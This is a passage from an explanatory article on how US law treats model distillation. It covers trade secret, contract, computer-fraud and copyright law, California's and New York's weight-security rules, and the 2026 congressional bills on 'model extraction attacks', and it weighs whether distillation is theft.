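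The comparison with distillation is imperfect because Compulife's competitors copied the contents of its secret database, while a distiller collects a model's answers and usually never obtains the secret weights. Tiwari also notes that an API customer has express permission to send queries. That applies to an honest subscriber who trains a competing model, but not to the campaigns that Anthropic alleges used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Federal law lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so a court might treat those campaigns more severely.

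Tiwari sees similar gaps in the other laws. A breach-of-contract claim works against a direct customer but not necessarily against someone who buys the answers from a reseller. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access without authorisation, but in *Van Buren* (2021) the Supreme Court decided that the Act does not cover people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain. This helps a distiller with a valid account, but is less helpful to one who returns under a false name after a ban.

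Copyright offers little help against distillation either. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another appeals court held that a work needs a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Most answers a distiller collects are probably unprotected, but Tiwari goes slightly too far in concluding that AI outputs have no copyright protection, since *Thaler* concerned an image whose applicant named a machine as its only author.

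Some US states require developers to secure their weights. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), the largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the lesion company has no duties under it. Developers must report the theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach from January 2027.

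### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House bill H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, defines "model extraction attack" rather than "theft". As introduced on 15 April 2026, it covers anyone who, without authorisation, extracts a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Their querying must also involve getting round access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs.

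Because this definition depends on querying, it doesn't seem to cover someone who copies a model file. The bill also protects only models that US persons own and offer through interfaces they control, so it probably wouldn't protect a model inside a phone app.

Under the bill, the US government would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers and the networks that sell them accounts. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would then publish a list of attackers and consider export restrictions against them. The president could also choose to freeze their property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which lists no vote by the full House.

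Senators introduced a related bill, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), in August. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December lawmakers were circulating language from the BLADE Act for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Harrigan and Whitesides introduced on 22 October, would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. It contains no penalties. NIST would have to start within 180 days of the bill becoming law and publish the standards within a year of completing them, but MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no deadline for completion.

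The House Science Committee now has the bill. Its countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to MeriTalk and The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), published before the bill's formal release, omits Cuba from its list.

### Is distillation theft?

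Representative Huizenga, who sponsors H.R. 8283, calls model extraction attacks "theft of US intellectual property". The House China committee wants the Commerce Department to treat them as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the cost. If copying is that cheap, companies have less reason to pay for the original research, but he gave no source for those percentages in the interview.

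Critics see a double standard in the US government's position. On 1 September, the Justice Department argued in a lawsuit against OpenAI that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, which needs no permission. About a week later, three US security agencies condemned Chinese distillation as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). A novelist whose book helped to train a model may reasonably ask why the model's answers deserve more protection than the book, and *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that the government cannot hold both positions.

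The two positions are compatible if the wrong is in how someone obtains the material. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. By similar reasoning, a company that uses false identities to collect answers does something wrong even if training on those answers is acceptable. A student model may also compete directly with its teacher, but news publishers also complain that language models compete with them.

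This defence does not cover all of H.R. 8283, because under the bill, breaking the owner's terms would count as an attack even without fraud. Many websites' terms forbid AI companies to collect their text. If breaching terms makes distillation theft, it is difficult to see why American developers who ignored those websites' terms should be treated differently.

The bill would also let owners decide which research and competition to allow, because it describes training as legitimate if it follows terms that the owner writes. Tiwari wants a law that would also cover American competitors and would allow legitimate research, interoperability testing and comparisons between products. Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that they could burden cloud providers and raise hard questions for US firms that build on Chinese open models.

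The bill could apply to the lesion company. Suppose the company is based in Germany, uses an American language model to write explanations of skin conditions, and trains a small model for its app on them. If the American provider's terms specifically forbid this, the company meets the definition of an attacker in the bill as introduced. Any foreign company that carries out such an attack counts as an "entity of concern", whether or not it has links to China or Russia. US officials would probably not want to punish the company, but the decision would be at their discretion.
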